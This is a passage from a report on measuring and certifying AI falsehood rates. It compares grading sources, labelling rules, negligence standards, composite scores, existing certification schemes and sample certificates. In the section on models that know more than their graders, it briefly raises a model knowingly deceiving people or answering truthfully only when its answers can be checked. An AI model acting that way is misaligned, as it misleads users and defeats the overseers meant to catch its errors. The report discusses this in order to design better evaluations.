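| Wikipedia | Wikipedia contradicts the claim or doesn't support it | Patchy coverage of obscure subjects |
| Open web search | The grader found contrary evidence, or no support, in the search results | Results are often fragments without context |
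| Expert judgement | Qualified people reject the claim | Experts are expensive and sometimes disagree |
| Standing adjudication body | An institution rules against the claim after weighing the evidence | Political or commercial interests may influence it |

Comparing a summary with its article measures faithfulness, which is the right target for a system that summarises contracts or answers from a fixed set of legal texts. But a certificate that a model "states falsehoods less than 1% of the time" is a claim about accuracy, which a faithfulness score can't establish.

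### Absent from the reference, or contradicted by it

Faithfulness and accuracy are easy to confuse when the source is a short reference answer. Suppose a benchmark asks when Marie Curie died, and the reference is "1934". The response "She died in 1934, in France" is true, but the reference doesn't mention France.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define two rules for such cases. Under the faithfulness rule, a response is a hallucination if it makes a claim that the reference does not support. Under the correctness rule, it is a hallucination only if one of its claims contradicts the reference or is specific, factual and false. Both rules accept a bare correct answer and reject a wrong answer or a correct one with a false detail added. They differ only when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference leaves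 out, such as France.

To see how much this matters, the researchers had three small open-weight models each answer 300 questions from three existing benchmarks. A human annotator labelled the 900 responses under the correctness rule, starting from the reference and consulting other sources when it didn't settle a claim. A second annotator labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.81). Language models then graded the same responses with a prompt for each rule. The shares below are calculated from the study's error counts.

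| Grader | Hallucinations, faithfulness rule | Hallucinations, correctness rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.2% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.1% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Human annotator | not labelled | 44.6% |

The rate at which GPT-5.4 flagged responses nearly halved when the rule changed, although the responses were the same. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 297 of the 300 responses from Mistral-7B, of which the annotator considered 153 hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 changed its verdicts far less, apparently because it interpreted the faithfulness prompt more leniently. So a certifier can't assume that two capable graders will interpret "hallucinated" the same way.

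The prompts also differed in length and layout, so Valjakka and colleagues tested those differences separately with GPT-5-mini. A more structured faithfulness prompt didn't bring the model's labels closer to the human ones, and a terser correctness prompt didn't make them worse. When they removed the added details and graded the responses again with the faithfulness prompt, the share of correct responses flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

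Even under the right rule, a weak grader can produce a misleading hallucination rate. By the human labels, Mistral-7B had the highest rate of the three models, at 51.0%. When Llama-3-8B graded under the correctness rule, Mistral-7B had the lowest rate, at 12.7%, because Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 Mistral-7B responses that humans had labeled as hallucinated.

Older automatic methods disagree even more. A program that tests whether the reference implies the response flagged 96% of the responses. A program that measures how many words the two share flagged about 30%, even after the researchers tuned its cutoff to the human labels. Published studies use different cutoffs, with some accepting a response with an overlap score of 0.3 and others requiring 0.5.

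Differences this large probably won't appear when graders use Wikipedia or the web, because those sources cover more than a reference answer of a few words, which omits almost everything a response might add. Open-ended answers need a broader source, but reference answers work well for very short responses. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 98.2% of 4,160 answers to short factual questions.

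### Wikipedia, web search and human graders

Zhao and colleagues tested how well different sources work for checking 786 claims from 18 biographies. Three students with full internet access judged each claim, and the majority verdict served as the truth.

| Method | Source | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | 70.0% |
| SAFE | Google Search | 84.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | Wikipedia, then Google Search for claims it doesn't support | 89.3% |

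Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's low agreement mainly to its reliance on a single Wikipedia page. For example, a biography of Lanny Flaherty says that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore counts that claim as unsupported because it checks only Flaherty's page, although the film's page supports it.

Searching the web causes different mistakes. SAFE rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations. Its five searches kept returning a fragment that listed "75 wins & 50 nominations" beside the words "Academy Awards", and the grader concluded that all 50 were Academy Award nominations. Zhao and colleagues' method searched once, used a wider selection of results, and found the right number.

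The test is small, and the researchers designed the method that performed best. Even that method disagreed with the students on more than 10% of claims, a high rate for a certificate with a 1% limit. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, but FActScore's missing pages push its falsehood rate upwards.

The correlations that Huang and Chen reported between Wikipedia-based and Google-based counts are useful for ranking models, but they don't show that the two sources give equal rates. If one grader always found twice as many unsupported claims as another, their counts would still correlate perfectly.

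Human verdicts vary as well. The students in Zhao and colleagues' test were unanimous on 685 of the 786 claims. The researchers reviewed 50 of the other cases and attributed only 24% to the students' mistakes. More often, the students interpreted a claim differently or applied different levels of strictness. For example, some accepted the claim that Pharaoh Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt" because he had defended the country against external threats, while others thought that defending a country was not the same as making it stable.

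Agreement was lower still in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), where two graduate students labelled 200 claims from FActScore's data and agreed on 73.0% of them. The model GPT-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77.0%, which the paper takes as support for using it as a grader. The model does seem about as reliable as a student. But at least one student was wrong on each of the 27% of claims where they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 13.5%. Matching their reliability is therefore weak evidence that a grader can measure a falsehood rate near 1%.

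Min and colleagues' annotators, who had to use Wikipedia, agreed with each other more often than these two students did. The fixed source probably helped, since they didn't have to decide which websites to trust. But a fixed source can also lead every annotator to the same wrong verdict. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that credited a film with several awards in one place and a single award in another, and the single award was the correct count.

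Specialists can settle claims that students can't, and for medical or legal answers a certifier should have them check at least a sample of the verdicts. Having them judge every claim would be too expensive. A practical compromise is to check claims against Wikipedia and the web, send unresolved ones to specialists, and count only contradicted or demonstrably false claims as errors. The certifier can report claims that remain unresolved separately, as suggested earlier for unverifiable ones.

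### Falsehoods that an AI system could have recognised

Evans and colleagues propose a more elaborate standard in *Truthful AI*. They target negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

The test of falsity uses a "ground truth process", in which evaluators gather all the available evidence, including any that emerged after the system made the statement, and estimate how likely the statement is to be false. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the context and on how confidently the system spoke. A claim that is more likely true than not can still fail if the system presented it as certain.

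Evans and colleagues want evaluators to have plenty of resources, hear evidence in the statement's favour, explain at least some decisions in detail, and revisit many of them. Investigating every claim this way would be impractical, so an automated check could predict the result, and evaluators would investigate only when the prediction was very uncertain. A falsehood rate based on the automated check would estimate the share of claims that a full investigation would reject.

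The test of negligence is whether an AI system could have known better. A system isn't at fault if it lacked the relevant information or if current AI can't understand the subject well enough. Its developer may be at fault, though, if the developer should have supplied the missing information. The test doesn't depend on how capable the particular system is, because otherwise companies could escape blame by deploying systems that were weak or only seemed weak.

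Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to judge negligence. One is to compare the system's answer with those of other AI systems built for similar purposes and put in the same situation. Suppose a sales system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only the UVB part. The claim is negligent if almost all comparable systems would have answered much more truthfully, for example by saying "I don't know". This method doesn't work well in a new field with few systems to compare, and it fails if the same incentives push every sales system to exaggerate. The evaluators could build their own system for comparison, but doing so for many fields would be expensive.

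The other way uses the accuracy scores described earlier, which run from 0 to 1. Evaluators score a set of statements, and developers train a group of benchmark AI systems to predict the scores. If $g(c)$ is the evaluators' score for claim $c$, $m(c)$ the benchmark's score and $\theta$ the minimum acceptable score, the claim is a negligent falsehood when

$$g(c)<\theta\quad\text{and}\quad m(c)<\theta.$$

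These examples use a minimum of 0.5:

| Claim | Evaluators | Benchmark AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie died in 1936 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Negligent falsehood |
| A date that every source gave wrongly until historians found a letter last month | 0.0 | 0.9 | False but not negligent |
| A true result that few sources mention | 1.0 | 0.2 | Not false |

Probabilities are an exception. If the evaluators consider an event 20% likely, the benchmark gives 60%, and the audited model gives 40%, the model isn't negligent because its estimate is closer to the evaluators' than the benchmark's is. Benchmark systems only have to score answers, not write them, so they need less tailoring to each field. But the method still depends on accuracy scores that evaluators may struggle to assign consistently.

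### Fault and falsity

Negligence is a sensible basis for penalties, since it would be unfair to punish a developer for an error that no current system could avoid. But a patient who takes a wrong dose suffers the same harm whether or not an AI system could have avoided the error.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims, of which 150 are false, and 60 of those are negligent falsehoods. Its falsehood rate is 1.5% and its negligent falsehood rate is 0.6%, so whether it meets a certificate's 1% limit depends on which rate the certificate uses. If every current model repeated the same misconception, comparing them might reveal no negligence, even though all their users would be misinformed. A certificate for buyers should therefore use the plain falsehood rate. The negligent rate is also worth publishing, because it shows how many of the errors the developer could reasonably be expected to fix.

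Evans and colleagues want the standard to rise over time, which would happen automatically as evaluators updated the comparison systems. If next year's systems detected 120 of the 150 false claims, the negligent rate would double to 1.2% and the unchanged model would fail. Evaluators could also raise the minimum score $\theta$.

A standard that starts lenient and rises over time avoids strict early rules that could make many useful systems too expensive to deploy, while still giving developers a reason to improve. Where falsehoods could do great harm, Evans and colleagues would require a minimum level of truthfulness regardless of what AI can currently achieve, even if that kept AI out of some uses for a while. But a rising standard makes rates from different years hard to compare, so a certificate based on negligence would need to name the benchmark version and have an expiry date.

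### Contested questions

People who have studied the evidence carefully still disagree on some factual questions, such as Evans and colleagues' example of how minimum wage laws affect unemployment. They suggest that a model would be negligent to state flatly that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, but that it should be allowed to say that the laws don't seem to reduce employment much in most places and that many people read the evidence differently.

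This is a reasonable rule for how a model should speak, but it changes what a falsehood rate measures. Flatly stating that a particular wage rise reduced employment would be negligent, and so would flatly stating that it didn't, although one of the two statements must be true. The rate would then include true statements made with too much confidence. Web search has the opposite weakness, since a grader that accepts any supporting page could approve both statements.

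The certifier should treat the effect on employment as an unsettled factual claim and include it in the published range of possible rates instead of choosing a side. An overconfident statement about it can also count against the model's calibration score. Many related claims can still go into the main rate, because a grader can check what a survey of economists found or a particular study concluded. Evans and colleagues point out that a model limited to such claims could still be useful, like a knowledgeable journalist whom users can question. But such a model could choose its evidence selectively, which a narrow falsehood rate would not count.

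### Political capture

People have a reason to influence any institution that rules on what is true. Evans and colleagues describe how a government or interest group might appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings then become precedents. If AI graders learn from those rulings, the bias could outlast the people who introduced it. A certifier could also abuse its position by approving only models trained to hold acceptable opinions.

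Commercial interests have similar motives. Evans and colleagues note that "smoking causes cancer" might have been unwelcome to powerful groups in the 1950s. It would have been enough for a tobacco company to get that one claim classed as contested, without controlling every verdict.

A small number of biased verdicts could determine whether a model is certified. If 2% of a model's claims concern politically sensitive subjects, a captured evaluator could move the falsehood rate by up to two percentage points, enough to make an otherwise perfect model fail a 1% limit. Publishing a separate rate for those subjects would expose much of the effect.

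Evans and colleagues suggest several other protections. Evaluators should base rulings on outside evidence instead of precedent, and models should be free to disagree with the evaluators as long as they make the disagreement clear. Having several evaluation bodies would make it harder for one group to control them all but easier to capture at least one, and a developer might then seek approval from the most lenient one. A decentralised body modelled on Wikipedia or a prediction market might be harder to capture because its members are numerous, scattered and hard to identify.

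Interested parties can influence verdicts based on Wikipedia or web search by editing articles and publishing web pages. But outsiders can see which page led to a verdict and challenge it. A certifier should publish the evidence for each disputed verdict, whatever source it uses.

### Models that know more than their graders

Evaluators also need to understand a subject at least as well as the model they are judging. Evans and colleagues compare an evaluator who knows less than the model to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Rejecting claims that evaluators can't verify denies users the benefit of the model's knowledge, but accepting them lets the model lie freely.

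Suppose a model makes 100 claims, and a grader can show that one is false but cannot determine whether ten others are true. Counting those ten as false gives a falsehood rate of 11%, and counting them as true gives 1%. Neither rate depends on whether the ten claims are actually true.

In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought that a group of human experts could still outperform AI on almost all questions. It is now harder to find graders who know more than the model. Claude Mythos 5 correctly answered most of the questions in AA-Omniscience, which covers more fields than any one grader is likely to have mastered. Questions with known answers understate the difficulty of grading, because the grader can look up the answers.

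The negligence test is weakest when only the audited model is capable enough to recognise that a claim is false. Comparable systems would make the same claim, so the benchmark would score it as accurate. The most capable model could therefore knowingly deceive people without counting as negligent. Evaluators could catch this by considering what the audited model knew, but that would bring back the incentive to make models seem weak.

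Another option is to test honesty, meaning whether a model states only what it believes. Evans and colleagues consider this useful extra evidence but don't want to rely on it alone. Nobody has a reliable way to tell what an arbitrary AI system believes, and a model that honestly states false beliefs still misinforms its users. An honesty rule could also reward developers for training models to believe convenient falsehoods.

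They suggest that people could instead use trusted AI systems to check the claims of untrusted ones, or certify the methods used to train a model. Both approaches require evidence that the trusted systems or methods work on claims that people can't check, because a model may answer truthfully only when people can check its answers. For now, a certificate should list the subjects its graders were competent to judge and cover only those.

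### Comparing the standards

Researchers could compare the standards by checking the same few thousand claims against each one, using claims from different subjects and recent models. Specialists would then investigate every claim on which the verdicts differed, plus a random sample of those on which they agreed, without knowing which verdict came from which standard. The random sample matters because Wikipedia, search engines and AI graders can all repeat the same mistake. If checking Wikipedia and then searching the web nearly always led to the same verdict as the specialists', certifiers could use that method for most subjects. If it failed mainly on law or medicine, they would need specialists for those subjects.

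The same claims could show whether the falsehood rate and the negligent rate differ much. If benchmark systems recognised 95% of the falsehoods that the specialists found, a model with a falsehood rate of 1% would have a negligent rate of about 0.95%, and it would hardly matter which rate was used. If the systems recognised half, the negligent rate would be 0.5%, and buyers would need to see both rates.

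To test for political bias, researchers could give the same evidence to panels with opposing political views. Claims both panels judged the same way could safely go into the main rate, while claims they disagreed on would belong in the published range.

Testing graders who know less than the model requires claims whose truth the researchers know but the graders can't look up, such as unpublished experimental results. A strong model would argue for a mixture of true and false claims, and non-specialists would judge them with help from another AI system. If these graders rejected nearly all the false claims and accepted nearly all the true ones, certifiers would have some basis for judging models that know more than they do. If the graders accepted persuasive false claims, a low falsehood rate in those subjects might only mean that the model was good at convincing them.

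## One set of answers scored under every definition

The audit in this section is invented. An auditor takes three sessions from model A, with six responses in total, and has graders split and check every response. This sample is far too small to certify anything, but it lets readers check each figure by hand.

| Session | Response | Claims | What the graders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | 12 | All true |
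| 1 | R2 | 8 | 1 minor error, a wrong middle initial |
| 1 | R3 | 10 | 2 unverifiable claims |
| 2 | R4 | 0 | The model said it didn't know |
| 2 | R5 | 5 | 1 major error, a wrong dose for a child |
| 3 | R6 | 5 | 1 minor error introduced with "probably", and 1 unverifiable claim |

Model A makes 40 claims in total. Of these, 34 are true, three are false and three are unverifiable.

| What the auditor reports | Calculation | Result |
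|---|---|---|
| False claims, as a share of all claims | 3 / 40 | 7.5% |
| False claims, as a share of verifiable claims | 3 / 37 | 8.1% |
| The same share of all claims, with unverifiable claims as errors | (3 + 3) / 40 | 15% |
| The same share of all claims, with the hedged error forgiven | 2 / 40 | 5% |
| Average share of false claims in the five answers | (0 + 12.5% + 0 + 20% + 20%) / 5 | 10.5% |
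| Responses with an error | 3 / 6 | 50% |
| Responses with an error, leaving out the abstention | 3 / 5 | 60% |
| Responses with a major error | 1 / 6 | 17% |
| Sessions with an error | 3 / 3 | 100% |
| Sessions with a major error | 1 / 3 | 33% |
| Average rate per user, with one user per session | (1/3 + 1/2 + 1) / 3 | 61% |
| Penalty points per claim, with weights of 1 and 5 | (1 + 5 + 1) / 40 | 0.175 |

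The choice of unit changed the rate most. The same three errors affected 7.5% of claims, 50% of responses and 100% of sessions. Severity had the next largest effect, with the response and session rates falling by two-thirds when only major errors counted. Treating unverifiable claims as errors doubled the claim-level rate, and not counting the hedged error cut it by a third. Averaging over answers raised it from 7.5% to 10.5%. How the abstention was handled made less difference, and excluding the unverifiable claims made hardly any.

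A different model could change that order. If model A corrected its three errors, every rate would be zero, whatever the unit, if unverifiable claims didn't count, but the claim-level rate would still be 7.5% if they did. The rule for unverifiable claims therefore matters more as models become more accurate. Abstentions matter more for a cautious model. If model A had also declined to answer R1 and R3, there would still be an error in 50% of its responses, but in 100% of its answers.

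### How two models swap places

Suppose model B answers the same six prompts, making ten claims per response, one of which is unverifiable. It makes four minor errors, all stated plainly. Each response in session 1 contains one, and the second response in session 2 contains the other.

| What the auditor reports | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, as a share of all claims | 7.5% | 6.7% | B |
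| The same, with unverifiable claims as errors | 15% | 16.7% | A |
| The same, with hedged errors forgiven | 5% | 6.7% | A |
| Average share of false claims per answer | 10.5% | 6.7% | B |
| Responses with an error | 50% | 67% | A |
| Sessions with an error | 100% | 67% | B |
| Responses with a major error | 17% | 0% | B |
| Penalty points per claim | 0.175 | 0.067 | B |

Model B makes more errors than model A, so it does worse per response. It does better per claim because its errors are spread over 60 claims, and better per session because they fall in only two of the three sessions. Each developer could truthfully advertise its model as the more accurate one by choosing a definition that favors it.

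### One score or several limits

A certifier could try to settle which model is better with a composite score. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, proposes one called HalluScore:

$$\text{HalluScore}=(1-\epsilon)^{0.4}\,\sigma^{0.3}\,(1-\phi)^{0.3}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of claims that contradict verified facts, $\phi$ is the share that can't be traced to any source, and $\sigma$ measures how similar the response's sentences are to each other. The formula multiplies the three parts, so a very low value for one lowers the score, however good the others are.

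Suppose models A and B both have a $\sigma$ of 1, and none of their false or unverifiable claims can be traced to a source. The formula gives 0.923 for A's pooled claims and 0.921 for B's, so the models are practically tied, with A slightly ahead. Only A gave a wrong dose for a child, but the formula has no term for severity.

The score also barely changes in the range that matters to a certifier. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1% lowers it by only 0.4% if nothing else changes. But a model could raise $\sigma$ by repeating itself, and going from 0.6 to 0.75 would raise the score by 6.9%, more than the 5.8% that model A would gain by correcting all three of its errors.

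Cherif tested HalluScore on answers from four small models and compared it with an automatic measure of quality based on matching reference answers. The correlation was 0.103, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in measured quality. Before Cherif reversed some component scores that turned out to point the wrong way, the correlation was −0.208. The paper reports a p-value of 0.04, but a correlation of 0.103 among the 180 test responses would give about 0.17, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. This weak result on small models doesn't discredit composite scores in general, but it shows that even a plausible formula needs evidence that its total tracks something buyers care about.

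The testing tool from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation goes further and turns a final score into an overall grade from A to E (*Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*). A grade is easy to read, but a hospital can't tell from an A what share of answers contain a dangerous error.

The alternative is to publish one primary rate and set companion limits on the things it leaves out. Suppose the primary rate is the share of answers with any error, and the certifier also requires major errors in fewer than 1% of answers, abstentions on fewer than 20% of prompts, and an average of at least six correct claims per answer. The two models then look quite different:

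| Companion limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors, under 1% of answers | 20% (fails) | 0% (passes) |
| Abstentions, under 20% of prompts | 17% (passes) | 0% (passes) |
| Correct claims, at least 6 per answer | 34 / 5 = 6.8 (passes) | 50 / 6 = 8.3 (passes) |

The buyer can now see that A failed because of its major error. The limits also prevent a model from lowering its primary rate by refusing hard questions or writing very little.

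Limits have drawbacks. A model with major errors in 0.99% of answers passes and one with 1.01% fails, although they are practically the same, and a developer whose model has passed has no further reason to improve it. Publishing the figures beside the limits solves much of this, because buyers can then compare models that passed. A certificate should still use separate limits, because an excellent result on one measure shouldn't make up for a dangerous result on another.

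### What existing schemes define

No standard or certification scheme from 2025 or 2026 appears to specify every choice involved in calculating a falsehood rate. Researchers haven't agreed on a single definition of hallucination either, as *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) points out.

The closest thing to a working certificate is AIUC-1, a scheme for AI agents from AIUC, a company that also insures them. Evans and colleagues considered this kind of industry-led certification in 2021 as an alternative to regulation by law. Under its hallucination testing requirement, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, outside experts must test for hallucinated outputs at least every three months and report their methods, findings and any fixes. The requirement sets no unit, formula or pass rate.

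According to LatticeFlow AI, AIUC-1 leaves the definition of a hallucinated output to a list of risks that companies base on how each application is used, so two certified agents may have passed tests for different things. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company with the certificate, says its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, but that figure isn't an error rate. BSI, the British standards body, which audits companies' operational controls for the scheme, says the certification also relies on adversarial testing. Adversarial prompts are meant to provoke failures, so even a published failure rate wouldn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

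The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), defines "hallucination and inaccuracy" as a tendency to produce incorrect or fabricated output with respect to universal facts or specific sources, such as company policies. This definition covers both accuracy and faithfulness, though a claim can meet one standard and fail the other. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis app needs more accuracy than one for customer enquiries. It says each organisation must set its own threshold, so a buyer who learns that an app passed also needs to know which threshold was used.

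International standards are less far along. In September 2026 the German standards institute DIN (2026) published a draft of ISO/IEC 23282, a standard for evaluating the accuracy of language systems, with comments open until 4 November. The draft's table of contents lists accuracy, precision and recall, methods for human evaluation, and several measures that compare a text with a reference, including BLEU and ROUGE. Neither hallucination nor the share of false claims appears in a heading, although the section on error criteria might cover them.

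BLEU and ROUGE, which IMDA also lists as options for free text, are poor substitutes for a falsehood rate because they count shared words or phrases. The Marie Curie response shares 30 of its 31 words with a reference that differs only in giving the correct year of death, so the simplest version of ROUGE would score it at about 97%. An entirely true response in different words would score lower.

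Two planned standards could fill the gap. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* describes the first, which will build on ISO/IEC 23282 and cover how to assess the quality of systems that generate text from prompts. Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed International standard on quality assessment* (2026) reports that IMDA proposed an international standard on the same subject in April 2026. The second, listed in ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI 25590* (2026), will give guidance on measuring the quality of generative AI's output. Both are in development, so their drafters could still require testers to state the unit, the reference standard and how they treat abstentions.

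The clearest rule so far about explaining a rate comes from a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarises hospital records. The company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. The attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, and the company denied any wrongdoing. If the company advertises such a metric, it must disclose "the meaning or definition" of it, according to the law firm Troutman (2024). Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that it may instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figure.

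A useful definition would state the unit, such as claims or summaries, because with 100 claims per summary, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 claims could mean that 1 in 1,000 summaries contains an error.

### Two certificate statements

The two statements below specify what these schemes leave open. The products, dates and limits are invented, and a real certifier would set the limits after consulting buyers. The first is for a medical information service.

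> Fewer than 0.5% of HealthGuide 2's answers contain a major error. We tested HealthGuide 2 with its web search and the instructions in use on 1 October 2026. This certificate ends after six months, or earlier if the developer changes any of these. The prompts are a random sample of the questions patients asked in English from April to September 2026, and we graded each answer in the context of its conversation. The rate is the number of answers with at least one major error, divided by the number of answers. An error repeated in a later answer counts again. A response that declines to answer and makes no factual claim is an abstention, not an answer. We publish the name, version and full prompt of the program that split the answers into claims. We counted factual claims, stated links between them, facts implied by advice (such as that a dose is safe), and claims about the service's own work.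 We left out greetings, pure value judgements, fiction, and predictions whose outcome is unknown. A claim is false if it contradicts the national clinical guidelines or the drug's official label. If neither covers the claim, three independent doctors decide by majority. An error is major if the same doctors decide it would be likely to change a reasonable patient's decision about treatment or about seeking care. All major errors have equal weight. If the doctors can't settle a claim that would be a major error if false, we count it as one. A hedged claim counts in full if its wording presents it as more likely true than not. Claims that only raise a possibility or state a probability count only in a separate calibration score. The service also met three other limits, with an error of any severity in fewer than 5% of answers, abstentions on fewer than 15% of prompts, and at least six correct,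 informative claims per answer on average. We publish the actual figures, and the share of answers that mislead without stating a falsehood.

The second is for a general assistant.

> Fewer than 5% of Assistant 4's factual answers contain a false claim. We tested Assistant 4 in its public app on 1 October 2026, with web search on and memory off. This certificate ends after one year, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its tools or its instructions. The prompts are a random sample of users' messages in English from September 2026, used with their consent, and we graded each answer in the context of its conversation. A factual answer is a response with at least one claim that counts. The rate is the share of factual answers with at least one false claim, and a repeated error counts again in each answer. We counted factual claims, stated links between them, factual premises of opinions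 and advice, and claims about the assistant's own work, which we checked against its logs. We left out greetings, pure value judgements, fiction, and predictions whose outcome is unknown. We publish the name, version and full prompt of the program that split the answers into claims. A claim is false if Wikipedia or reliable web sources contradict it. A model that the developer could not train against made the first check, and people reviewed a sample of its verdicts. We treated contested questions, and claims that no source confirmed or contradicted, as unsettled. Specialists investigated a random sample of answers whose only possible errors were unsettled claims. We assumed that the rest contained errors equally often, and we publish the lowest and highest possible rates. Errors of every severity count equally in the main rate. A hedged claim counts in full if its wording presents it as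 more likely true than not. Claims that only raise a possibility or state a probability count only in a separate calibration score. A response that declines to answer and makes no factual claim is an abstention, and we report refusals for safety reasons separately. The assistant also met three other limits. Fewer than 1% of its factual answers contained major errors, meaning those likely to change what a reasonable user decides or does. It abstained on fewer than 10% of prompts that asked for facts, and its factual answers averaged at least four correct, informative claims. We publish the actual figures, and the share of answers that mislead without stating a falsehood.

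The first clause of each certificate names the exact system so that buyers don't mistake what it covers. Zeltser, who advises buyers on AIUC-1, tells them to identify which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered.

The medical certificate is stricter about serious errors. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) notes that a healthcare application may have very little tolerance for hallucination. For that reason, the medical certificate counts an unsettled claim as an error if it could change a patient's decision. The general certificate instead uses an estimate of how many unsettled claims are false, so that accurate answers about obscure subjects aren't penalised.

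Model A would fail both certificates. Under the medical one, R5 alone puts its rate at 20%, and the rate would reach 60% if the unsettled claims in R3 and R6 could each change a patient's decision. Under the general one, R2, R5 and R6 contain false claims and R3 might, so its rate is between 60% and 80%. Model B would meet the main medical limit if none of its unsettled claims could change a patient's decision. It would still fail the medical certificate, because 67% of its answers contain some error and the companion limit allows fewer than 5%.
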